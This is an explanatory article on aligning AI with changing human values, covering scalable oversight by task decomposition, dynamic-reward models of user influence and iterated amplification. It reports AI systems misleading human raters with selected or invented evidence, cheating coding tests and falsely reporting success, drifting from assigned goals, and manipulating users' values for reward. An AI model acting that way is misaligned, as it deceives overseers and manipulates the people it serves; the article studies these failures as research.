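# Aligning AI with changing human values by splitting tasks into parts that people can check

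## Two problems: judging work beyond human ability and following values that change

An AI system, or its output, is aligned if it does what the people it serves want and would endorse. Developers pursue alignment mostly by having people rate what their systems produce. But the work can become too hard for a person to rate, and people's values can change after the rating ends. Some researchers hope to address both problems by splitting hard tasks into parts small enough for a person to check, and by continuing the checks for as long as the system is in use.

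*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea and its main risk with the example of booking a group dinner. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions) has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in the group. It can use three small programs. One asks a guest which restaurants they like, another finds a restaurant that all the guests like, and the third books a table at a given restaurant.

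Suppose one guest likes restaurants A and B, a second likes B and C, and a third likes B, D and E. A sensible arrangement of the programs asks all three guests, finds that they share only B, and books one table there. A bad arrangement books a table at every restaurant a guest likes before asking the next guest, and looks for the overlap only at the end. The group then has seven tables at five restaurants, including three at B, when it needs only one. Someone who inspected each step separately would have found nothing to object to, because it is fine to ask a guest about restaurants and fine to book a table at a place a guest likes.

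Splitting the dinner into subtasks (asking, comparing and booking) is called decomposition, and combining their solutions into a complete one is called recomposition. Both arrangements use the same decomposition and differ only in recomposition. A person would spot the fault here at once because the whole program is about ten lines long. The interesting cases are those where nobody can understand the complete solution well enough to judge it.

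### Learning from people's judgements

A common way to train a system to act starts with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action or outcome. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things, the reward function scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system learns to do what the rule rewards, which may not be what the rule's author intended. For example, a rule that gave the dinner agent one point per confirmed booking would give a high score to the program that booked seven tables.

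Good rules are hard to write. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind's safety team, that avoids writing them. A simulated robot begins by moving at random. A person watches two short clips and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. The software finds the reward function that best explains the person's choices, and reinforcement learning trains the robot on that function. The person then compares new pairs of clips, chosen where the software's estimate of the reward is least certain. Learning a backflip took about 900 choices, which was less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which mainly favored backward rotation and gave a bonus for height, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly.

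Developers now use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This method depends on people recognising good output when they see it, even if they can't describe what makes it good. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly taken this ability for granted, and cites a review which found that most of the major papers on the method give no figures for how much their raters agreed.

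Raters in the 2017 work had already misjudged what a robot was doing. The robot was meant to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. The fix worked because the researchers knew what grasping looks like and could tell they had been fooled.

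### When people cannot judge the output

Language models can fool their raters in much the same way without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program it had written. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, so they could measure how the models' correctness and the raters' accuracy changed after the models were trained on human feedback or a close imitation of it. For programs, the raters' approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the raters' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. For passages, when the reward model was built from ordinary users' preferences, raters accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before the training and 70.2% after it. The trained models defended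 wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple tests a rater would think of.

The time limits partly explain this result, since people without a time limit had supplied the correct answers. The experiment therefore tested rushed judges as a stand-in for judges who would fail even with unlimited time. The models were also small, at seven billion parameters. But the mechanism doesn't depend on time limits or small models, because training rewards what the judge approves, whether or not it is correct.

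How often reviewers will approve work that is wrong depends on the task. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) separate tasks that merely lack clear criteria from tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. People can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to define what makes it one. It is much less clear that they can tell what a large set of experiments implies about the safety of the next AI system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on tasks of the second kind, training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch. They also cite developers' own figures on impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They concede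 that many errors like these are still fairly easy to catch, but worry that errors on harder tasks would be harder to see.

Besides the difficulty of the work, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that supervision also breaks down when an agent works faster than a person can review, or works in a field the reviewer does not know.

Scalable oversight is the general name for the problem of supervising AI work that is too large or too hard for a person to judge directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces one definition to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who saw the difficulty as making good use of limited human attention. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) instead stresses that the supervised systems may outperform people at most of the skills the task requires. Mai and colleagues use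 the term even more narrowly, for supervising AI that is beyond human intelligence.

Decomposition methods, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarises them, break a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine. In debate, another family of methods, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. These methods are still mostly at the research stage, and *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

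### When people's values change

Even if raters could judge everything perfectly, their judgements can still go out of date. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives everyday examples: a beginner wants long explanations and an expert does not, and the same person may welcome speculation in a casual chat but resent it in a serious decision. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a whole society's values change over years, decades or even centuries, while a system's users and their values change sooner.

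There is some direct evidence that a record of people's values can become outdated quickly. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as number of children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons were repeated, and people changed their answers to them roughly 6 to 20% of the time on average, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Simple AI models trained on each person's answers made more mistakes for people who changed their answers more often. For the 153 people in the least steady group, in three of the four tests, the models' predictions also got worse the further they were from the answers used in training.

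Two weeks is a short time for someone's morals to change, so some of this instability must come from inattention. But it is not pure noise, because Keswani and colleagues find that it correlates with how hard a person found the choice and how many factors they weighed. The study cannot show which changed answers reflected a change of mind.

A longer view needs a model. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, work at Google DeepMind and simulate people who each have a personal AI assistant. A person's values are a point in space, the assistant keeps its own estimate of that point, and the values that would best suit the person's circumstances slowly drift. At each step the assistant's estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values. The person moves a fraction w towards what circumstances favour, and a fraction α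 back towards the assistant's estimate, because an assistant built around someone's past views tends to reinforce them. For one person and a steady drift of speed v, the equations settle down with the person trailing behind circumstances by

v(α + λ) / (λw).

With the simulation's default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, λ = 0.1, α = 0.1), the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 for a person with no assistant. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly, the lag rises to 0.44. People in the model may not notice the lag, because they stop using an assistant only when it disagrees with them, and both can be out of date together.

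The result depends on the assumptions that circumstances determine a best set of values, which many people would deny about morality, and that the assistant can only pull its user back toward earlier values. Still, it shows how an assistant could hold someone back by being faithful to their record. The extreme case is usually called lock-in, the fixing of a person's or a society's present values in a way that prevents or ignores later change. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) raised the concern that a model trained on the language of one period may make that period's norms harder to change.

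AI systems can also change the standards by which people judge them. For example, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) suggests that widespread use of AI may make people more accepting of AI systems that act on their own. Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyze such cases formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

The changes discussed so far are in people's values, and they are easy to confuse with changes in an AI system's own aims. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* argues that advanced systems may well have aims that develop over their lifetime, so designers would have to guide that development as well as choose a starting point. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found a modest version of this in the models of its day. When agents had to switch between goals, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was prone to drifting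 substantially from the goal it was supposed to keep.

The distinction matters because the obvious fix for one problem makes the other worse. A system whose aims never change does not drift, but if those aims copy what people wanted in 2026, it will be wrong by 2046. The system should instead steadily follow people's current judgement. Mai and colleagues address changes in people's values and say that their proposal does not directly deal with a model's internal objectives.

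### Where the two problems meet

Some methods of scalable oversight make it harder for AI to follow values that change. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems that people have already aligned help to judge stronger ones, which can then help to judge even stronger ones. Mai and colleagues object that this removes people from the process after the first round. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the same method more favourably, as grounded ultimately in human judgement. But if people give that judgement only once, at the start, it reflects only the values they held then.

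Decomposition can address both problems if people judge the small parts and keep doing so, because each judgment can bring their current values into the work. In Mai and colleagues' version, a strong model splits the task and recombines the results. An AI of about human ability, regularly retrained on people's feedback, solves and judges the subtasks.

If the guests in the dinner example have become vegetarians a year later, asking them again will reveal the change, and a judge with up-to-date values will reject a booking at a steakhouse. But if they have instead come to think it rude to hold tables they will not use, even a judge with up-to-date values will miss the fault when checking one booking at a time, because it appears only when the bookings are viewed together.

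One of the two open questions is whose values count, and from what time. A limited pool of raters currently supplies the preferences for systems that serve billions of people, and even for one person, the latest answer is not obviously the right one. Many participants in the kidney study came to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone whether this reflected fatigue, which an AI system should ignore, or a clearer view of what mattered to the participants, which it should follow. Some philosophers would settle such questions through a fair process instead of a fixed list of values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* finds this approach more plausible but argues that someone then has to define the fair process.

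The approach also depends on good solutions to the parts usually combining into a good solution to the whole task. Mai and colleagues hypothesize that a model rewarded for aligned solutions to subtasks will also learn to combine them in aligned ways, because it learns the intent behind the rewards. They call this part-to-complete generalization. They expect it to hold to some extent and leave experiments to determine how far.

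## What it means to be aligned with someone whose values change

Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Obeying would go against what she asked for when she was thinking about her health, but refusing would overrule an adult's choice about what to eat.

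Carroll and colleagues begin their 2024 paper with this example, then add a complication. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well, the assistant will soothe her. Alice ends up sincerely happy with her diet, but the Alice who gave the first instruction would have been horrified. Two people who share an assistant can disagree just as sharply, but the assistant usually can't settle their dispute by turning one of them into the other, as it can with Alice.

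Tomašev and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI changed people's minds. In one, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In the other, short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

### A decision process in which the person changes too

The standard model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action, the world moves from its current state to a new one with a certain probability, and a reward function scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total score over H steps, where H is the horizon. The reward function stays the same throughout.

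Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process consists of:

- S, the states s that the world can be in;
- Θ, the cognitive states θ that the person can be in;
- A, the actions a that the AI can take;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each cognitive state, which gives the score that the person would assign to the step while in θ.

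A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs, moods and preferences, because current methods of learning from feedback cannot separate them. Each R_θ also scores steps that the person would live through in a different cognitive state. This matters because people have opinions about such cases and can, for example, object now to a future in which they are happily deceived.

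A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ, with that one function scoring every step. If some policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach, the AI can follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives a step 10 points if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him the theories. Influenced Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to showing more theories. The problem is normatively ambiguous because the best policy for natural Bob is never to show the theories, while the best for influenced Bob is always to show them.

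Most people will side with natural Bob. But an appendix to the paper has a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana gives being left alone 10 points and being nudged −100. Once the nudge has energised her, she gives being left alone −100 and being nudged 100. Here many people would side with the energised Diana, or at least hesitate. Anyone who thinks the AI should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana has to accept that no formula using only these numbers gives the right answer in both cases.

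The obvious objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on this omission, but doubt that anyone could get people to express every morally relevant fact as a score.

Using a single reward function that treats Bob's state of mind as one more fact about the world would not solve the problem, because the designer would still have to decide whose evaluation that function represents at each step. Even if Bob has one true reward function underneath his changing ones, the designer could not find it without a complete model of his biases, unless he had none.

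### How ordinary objectives reward influence

The most natural choice is to score each moment by the values the person has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call the total of these scores the real-time reward. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning use something close to it, since they add up clicks that users make in whatever frame of mind they have at the time.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it gets −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one, for a total of 100(H − 2). If it does nothing, it gets 10H.

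| Horizon | Always influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influence therefore pays from the third step onwards. (Two tables in the paper's appendix put the threshold earlier, which does not fit these rewards.)

A defender of real-time reward could answer that natural Bob should have scored becoming a conspiracy theorist lower than −100 if it is really so bad for him. Natural Bob could lower his score as the horizon grew, until influencing him no longer earned more reward. But influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop adjusting them.

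Real-time reward can even favour something that the person opposes in every state of mind. In another of the paper's examples, the person at first gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After being influenced, they give 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. They prefer to be left alone by 5 points in both states. Yet over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The higher numbers show that the person is better off after being influenced only if a point means the same thing in both states.

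An alternative is to fix the reward function at the start, on the theory that an AI that ignores later changes in the person has no incentive to cause them. Developers use roughly this initial reward when they train a system over long interactions with a reward model that they built beforehand and do not update. If Bob is in his natural state at the start, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories and draws him back in if he recovers.

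Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, which resembles the lock-in of a whole society's values on a smaller scale. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a client wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then keeps encouraging those patterns. Periodic retraining may not free someone who is locked in, because he will sincerely ask for the same behavior.

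Initial reward can also push people away from the values it is supposed to serve. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he comes to hate life as a poet and scores each further step of it at −10. The initial reward function still rewards encouraging him, so the assistant continues. One can build similar cases in which the person ends up arbitrarily miserable.

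Some readers will think that Derek knew his ambition could make him unhappy and that it deserves respect. Carroll and colleagues are more troubled by keeping someone unhappy for a goal he no longer has.

Under one definition, an AI's policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths their cognitive state could take, compared with the AI always doing nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. The definition includes side effects and doesn't require the AI to intend the influence.

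### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. In the table, r(t, θ) is the score the person gives step t when in cognitive state θ. This state is θ_0 at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end. Sums run over all steps, and the AI maximises their expected value. The last two columns show the resulting policy for Bob when he starts in his natural state and for Derek.

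| Notion | What the AI maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(t, θ_t) | Converts him, if H is at least 3 | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Σ r(t, θ_H) | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | Σ r(t, θ_0) | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ over t and θ of P(θ_t = θ if the AI does nothing) × r(t, θ) | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
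| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(t, θ_t), using only policies that do not influence the person | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | r(t, θ_t) for the current step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(t, θ*) for one chosen θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum (explained below) | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

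The argument for real-time reward is that people should judge each moment as they live through it. Final reward relies on hindsight, since people often understand their lives better afterwards. But final reward ignores every objection that the AI removes before the end. With final reward, a single step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, because the converted Bob gives his conversion 100 points and an unconverted Bob would give being left alone only 10.

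Final reward also resembles how developers train language models on human feedback. A rater judges an answer after reading all of it, in the frame of mind the answer has produced, so flattery and a confident tone can raise the rating. The comparison is loose, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the same training looks more like myopic reward if each whole answer counts as a single step.

Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid both manipulation and lock-in. Because people's values change even without AI, this objective scores each step by the values the person would probably have had by then if the AI had done nothing. But without the AI, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the objective scores every step by that ambition and the assistant pushes him into a life he hates. The objective also doesn't reward the AI for helping someone develop better values than they would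 otherwise have had.

A stricter designer could keep real-time reward and forbid all influence. In most of the paper's examples, this leaves the AI with nothing to do. It would also rule out much of what people want from an AI tutor or therapist.

Myopic reward is meant to prevent manipulation by making the AI ignore the future. It fails for Derek because the push into poetry looks good to him when it happens.

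With privileged reward, the designer picks one cognitive state and treats the person's judgement in that state as correct. Perhaps the best-known candidate is AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Nobody can put a person into that state and ask them, so somebody has to guess what they would say. Even a good choice of θ* does not guarantee that the person keeps those values. If the designer privileges Derek's ambition, the assistant makes him a poet and he loses that ambition.

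ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable, meaning that every reachable version of the person expects at least as much total reward from it as from an AI that does nothing. It then rules out any of these policies if another of them is better for at least one version of the person and worse for none.

This approach works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. The approach doesn't help Bob or Diana, because one version of each objects to any influence, so the AI must do nothing.

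All eight notions either permit influence that the paper's authors find objectionable or are so cautious that the AI often does nothing. The examples are tiny and use numbers the authors chose, so they show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows every R_θ and how people move between cognitive states. A real system would have the same problems and would also have to learn these things about people.

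### Why changing the planning horizon does not help

Converting Bob raises the system's reward only from the third step, so training it to look no more than two steps ahead could protect him. A shorter horizon rules out manipulation that takes many steps to carry out or to produce a reward, but not influence that is rewarded immediately. For example, clickbait gets a click now but makes the reader distrust later recommendations, so a recommender that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further will mostly avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

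Longer horizons make other kinds of influence worthwhile, and Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases. In these cases, there are finitely many states, nothing happens by chance, and the person has two cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then maximising real-time reward over any long enough horizon means changing the person. The AI loses reward only once, when it makes the change, but the total gain grows with every further step.

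Influence can also score higher than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the AI must commit at the start to either influencing the person or doing nothing. Doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps. The changed person then gives 9 points to the next step and one point fewer to each step after that, eventually going below zero. Over 5 steps, influence earns 4 points and doing nothing earns 5. Over 6 steps, influence is ahead by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead up to 15 steps. At 16 steps it falls behind again, by 15 to 16. A designer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to make this system safer would therefore create an incentive to influence the person.

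It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. For example, a recommender might choose one video at a time but score each by the predicted length of the whole session. If its developers repeatedly retrain it on the resulting sessions and its predictions become accurate, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans over the whole session.

The same uncertainty applies to Mai and colleagues' proposal, in which a judge with up-to-date values scores the subtasks. If the planner's training counts only scores on the current task, the objective is close to myopic reward. If it also counts scores on later tasks, after the judge has learned the person's newer values, the objective is close to real-time reward, and the planner can earn higher scores by changing those values.

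### Weighing the interests of different selves

Philosophers faced this problem before AI researchers did. Parfit discussed the view that it is rational to act on one's present aims, without giving special weight to the aims one will have later. Carroll and colleagues compare this view to initial reward. Parfit also discussed the view that a person should do what will be best for them in the long run. This is harder to turn into a formula because the person's idea of what is best may change. In earlier work, Parfit argued that nobody can judge their life from outside time, since they always judge it at a particular moment. The designer of an AI assistant is in effect looking for such a timeless view of someone else's life.

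In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew tries to find a rational way to make decisions that will change one's values, such as whether to have a child or move to another country. He argues that people facing such a choice should think of themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves, and pick the option with the highest expected value according to a weighted average of those selves' values.

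Simon Goldstein's draft *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* applies the rule to an AI's own goals. In its example, an AI values each paperclip at 1 point and has made 500. It can keep this goal and make 500 more, or switch to a goal that values each staple at 10 points and make 500 staples. If it keeps its goal, its present and future selves both give the outcome 1,000 points. If it switches, its present self gives the outcome 500 points and its future self gives it 5,000. With equal weights, the average for switching is 2,750, so under the rule the AI should switch.

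Goldstein likes this result because the AI would let people change its goals. He also sees a danger that the AI would try to acquire whatever goals are easiest to score highly on, or manipulate people into giving it such goals. Real-time reward creates the same problem with a person's values, since the AI could score higher by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy.

Pettigrew anticipated a version of this worry and suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values. In Goldstein's example, the staple-loving self would need a weight below one ninth for the AI to keep its original goal.

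The weights matter just as much for Bob. At each step, influence is worth −100 to the present Bob and 100 to the Bob it creates, while leaving him alone is worth 10. If the present Bob has weight w, the average value of influence is 100 − 200w, which is below 10 only if w is more than 0.45. Giving the two Bobs equal weight would therefore narrowly protect him. But if each step counts as a separate self with equal weight, the present Bob's weight drops to a third at a horizon of three steps, and influencing him then has a higher average value than leaving him alone.

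Giving more weight to selves similar to the current one would fix this, but then the improved selves of the people who would change most for the better would hardly count, which is a mild form of lock-in.

Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's theory is a significant step forward but see two difficulties. First, a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision can end up with inconsistent plans, even if the weights are reasonable. Second, it is unclear how to separate the weight Bob gives to a future self from the values he already has, since his horror of becoming a conspiracy theorist seems to include a view about how much that later Bob's happiness should count. Other philosophers, including L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard, have argued that decisions that change the self have no rational basis at all.

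Philosophers who study nudging, the practice of steering people's choices without forcing them, have looked for a simpler test. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Bob would judge that he was better off once he had been converted, so Pettigrew suggested that the person should approve both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends that condition to longer sequences of actions. This protects Bob, but it also lets Diana veto her trainer when she is tired.

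### When a change of values is legitimate

It is easier to choose between the two versions of Bob if we ask how each came to have his values. Nora Ammann takes this approach in her essay series *The Value Change Problem*. She argues that human values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence these changes. An AI system can therefore go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones.

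Ammann judges a change in values by how far the person determined it themselves. This explains why tricking someone into a belief seems worse than giving them a book they asked for. The test is less helpful for Alice, whose request to the assistant was meant to bind her later self, because both the instruction and the wish to cancel it are her own. Ammann presents the test as preliminary and does not claim that it settles every case.

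Much recent work focuses on the danger of preventing change. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, finds that studies of adaptive systems commonly hold that alignment should respond to gradual changes in norms and expectations instead of relying on a snapshot of them. The simulation by Tomašev and colleagues supports this view, but its assistants never choose actions to influence what people will want. An assistant that plans ahead to earn approval could exploit this responsiveness, as the system that converts Bob does.

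Because people's values can be changed illegitimately, others have specified what kind of influence would be acceptable. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which tries to convince an audience, with the inquiry philosophers have practised since Socrates. It argues that such inquiry is so far the only general model for systematically changing people's views while leaving their judgement their own. An assistant built on this model would question Bob about his beliefs instead of supplying new ones. However, a system trained on approval could learn to ask leading questions. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), which deals with long relationships between people and AI, acknowledges that legitimate change is still hard to tell from undue influence in practice.

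Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend the formalism most directly, in *Constructive Alignment*. They object that ParetoUD makes alignment trivial because doing nothing always satisfies it, but this overstates the problem. Doing nothing always counts as unambiguously desirable, but ParetoUD rejects it whenever another policy is better for at least one version of the person and worse for none, as in Taylor's case. Kanwal and Tran also make the more modest point that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, which Carroll and colleagues say themselves.

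Kanwal and Tran's model keeps track of the person's beliefs separately from their preferences, and separates what the AI does from how its designers arrange the interaction. The AI then tries to improve the person's well-being within limits:

- It should not create lasting conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and deeper values.
- The person should be able to endorse the whole course of events at the end.
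- Their preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- Factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences should not be expected to grow.
- When the AI is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

If the conspiracy theories are false, the limit on factual errors forbids converting Bob but allows the trainer to nudge Diana. The original formalism could not distinguish the two cases because their scores are identical. The limit does not help with Derek, who need not have been wrong about anything, and Kanwal and Tran do not apply it to moral disagreements.

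The limit on influence depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is an AI that does nothing, Bob's conversion and Diana's workout count as equally large changes. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor, which would permit much more influence. They deliberately leave open the baseline and the amount of influence to allow, so designers still have to make the moral judgement that Carroll and colleagues could not find a formula for.

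Kanwal and Tran's formula for influence measures the distance at each time t between the preferences expected under the AI's policy and those expected under the baseline. They limit both the sum of these distances and the largest one. They describe the second limit as a restriction on the speed of change, but their definition restricts the total distance from the baseline at any given time. Someone who judges one subtask cannot check either limit, because both require comparing how the person's preferences change over the whole period with how they would have changed under the baseline. If an assistant recommends a slightly more extreme video each day for a year, the judge could reasonably approve every recommendation without noticing how much the viewer's preferences had changed over the year.

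## Iterated amplification: a person coordinating copies of a model

Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a new transit system. A person comparing them may judge badly because there is so much to consider. Data on how such systems turn out would be more reliable, but it takes about ten years to arrive, which is too slow for training an AI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) suggests that a person split the question among copies of an AI model. One copy compares how useful the two systems would be, another compares their costs, and a third looks for risks. The person then uses the answers to choose a design, which requires value judgements, such as how to weigh costs now against costs decades later.

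The model learns to give the combined answers on its own, and its improved copies then help the person with harder questions. The method is called iterated amplification because this process repeats.

### How the training works

Let H be the person and X the model. Amplify^H(X) is the team of H and several copies of X. To answer a question Q, H first asks a subquestion Q₁, and a copy of X returns a subanswer A₁. H reads it and asks the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H gives a final answer A.

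At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that are easy enough to do alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle, X learns the answers to the harder questions, and so on. X can keep learning from the team as long as the team does a little better than X alone, even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one.

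H cannot answer the enormous number of questions that X needs for its training, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H. It only has to learn which subquestion H would ask next and how H would combine the subanswers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H and copies of X answer some questions together, and the software records every decision that H makes.
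2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with copies of X.
4. X trains to predict the answers from the third process.

H′ needs new records throughout, because X's subanswers change as X improves and H′ has to predict how H would respond to them.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learns in a similar loop. It searches ahead to find better moves than its neural network would pick without searching, then trains the network to pick those moves. The rules of the game determine who won, but in iterated amplification no outside score defines a good answer. The goal is implicit in which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers, so two people with the same facts and different priorities would train different models. Christiano and colleagues want X to learn the goal as it becomes competent. The usual alternative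 is to write down a reward function first and then train a capable agent to maximise it.

This gives the person, H, the job that went wrong in the dinner example. H would decide whether to compare the guests' answers before or after booking. Mai and colleagues were inspired by iterated amplification, but they give this job to an AI planner because they doubt that people can keep decomposing tasks as the tasks get more complex. A model, H′, also does most of the decomposing in the 2018 method, but it learns to do so by imitating a person, while the planner learns from rewards.

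The finished X answers a question directly instead of working through the subquestions. It may use a quite different method, but ideally it gives the answer that an exponentially large team of copies of H would have reached. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important because solving a problem in independent pieces is often much slower than considering it whole. But it also means that people supervised steps that the finished model no longer takes.

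### Five puzzles with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles, each of which asks questions about a large set of facts.

| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | Evaluate those variables, then look up the result | 6,000 |
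| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this one? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

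Suppose the question is where item 7 lands after five shuffles. H asks where item 7 lands after two shuffles, and a copy of X answers 20. H asks where item 20 lands after two shuffles, and another copy answers 41. H then looks up where a single shuffle sends item 41. In every puzzle, H can look up the simplest facts of this kind, and the answers are always correct.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a model directly on correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five puzzles and was at worst modestly slower, though it took about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, far too many to ask of an expert. Christiano and colleagues report that iterated amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of decomposition, and fewer than ten thousand for two of the puzzles. X still trained on a vast number of answers, but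 H′ and the copies of X produced them, so the method needs less of the expert's time.

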